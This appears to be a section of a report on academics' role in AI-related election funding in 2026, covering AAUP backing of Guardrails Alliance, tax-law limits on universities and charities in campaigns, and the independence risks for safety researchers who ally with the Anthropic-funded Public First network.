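Academics appear in the records mainly through a union, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). In *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, Wimbish (2026) confirms that the AAUP was among the first funders of Guardrails Alliance, along with the American Federation of Teachers, the Working Families Party and others. Wimbish doesn't say how much each gave. Gage also lists the AAUP among the group's backers.

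The AAUP represents professors in general, and its interest in AI comes mostly from what is happening on campus. It wants faculty to control how universities adopt AI, has criticized administrators for signing expensive contracts with AI firms, and has complained that technology companies treat higher education as a "cash cow". It also endorsed a federal bill to pause data center construction, citing the safety of local communities and of humanity. It formed its own political action committee for the midterms to campaign for causes such as tuition-free college and academic freedom. Its support for Guardrails Alliance isn't evidence that academic safety researchers organized politically.

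Individual academics seem to have given money too. Citation Needed, which groups donors by employer, lists $500,000 to Public First under "University of California". The money presumably came from one or more employees, since a public university wouldn't donate to a super PAC. The entry doesn't show whether the donors study AI.

The clearest link between academic work and the new Congress is probably Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and won a House seat in California. Academics helped supply the ideas in SB 53, his best-known law, but other people paid to help elect him. In October, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting him.

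### What the law allows

Academic groups are missing from the records partly because they can't legally appear there. US tax law forbids charities, including private universities and most research nonprofits, from supporting or opposing a candidate. A charity that endorses a candidate or gives to a super PAC can lose its tax exemption. Public universities face similar restrictions, largely because states don't let them spend public money on campaigns.

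Other kinds of nonprofit have more freedom. Public First Action can do some election work because it is a social welfare organization, whose donors get no charitable tax deduction. The AAUP's Ohio branch, a professional association, warns donors on its *Advocacy & Defense Fund* page that their gifts aren't deductible either. An academic center can't get around the ban by giving its own money to such a group.

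Professors can donate, volunteer and endorse candidates as private citizens on their own time, as long as they don't use university money, staff or email, or imply that the university agrees with them. Many doctoral students and postdocs are foreign citizens without permanent residence, and so can't legally donate to American candidates or super PACs.

During a campaign, a university group can still publish research on AI policy and offer the same briefing to every candidate in a race. It needs to be careful about timing and wording, since a report that grades two candidates a week before the vote may look like an endorsement. The rules are looser for local ballot measures. Tax law treats them as legislation, so a charity can take a side within its ordinary lobbying limits, or just tell residents how much water and electricity a proposed data center would use.

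### Allies with Anthropic's money

Academics who want strong regulation will often find Public First on their side, and refusing all contact with it would cut them off from some of the best-funded opponents of Leading the Future. Without the Public First network, Bores would have faced $8 million in attacks with much less help. Someone who thinks one side's policies are dangerous also has reason to treat the two sides' money differently.

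Anthropic sells AI models and has its own reasons to prefer some rules to others. Critics cited by Citation Needed suspect that the policies it supports would benefit its business. Its interests and those of safety researchers can quickly diverge, as they did over the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October. A professor who had just appeared in a Public First campaign would have been in a poor position to criticize the bill, and opponents could have dismissed any criticism as a quarrel among allies.

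Few voters are likely to distinguish between good and bad AI companies as carefully as safety researchers do. Campaign Legal Center groups Anthropic and OpenAI together as "Big AI". Guardrails Alliance has spent its money telling people that AI industry money is a reason to reject a candidate, and people who accept that may apply the same reasoning to a professor with AI industry funding. Nobody has measured how much trust academics lose through such funding.

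Public First Action doesn't publish a full list of its donors, which makes the risk harder to judge. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized this secrecy. An academic who demands openness from AI companies will look inconsistent when working with a group that hides its funders. Before agreeing to help, the academic can ask for the names of the largest donors and treat a refusal as a reason to decline.

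Working separately toward the same law is safer than joining the campaign. A research group can publish its position on a bill before any super PAC does, take no payment for advice, and refuse to let its name or footage appear in election ads. It should also keep track of where it disagrees with Anthropic. If the company weakens a bill or withholds evidence in a given year and the group says nothing about it, the alliance has probably started to reduce the group's independence.
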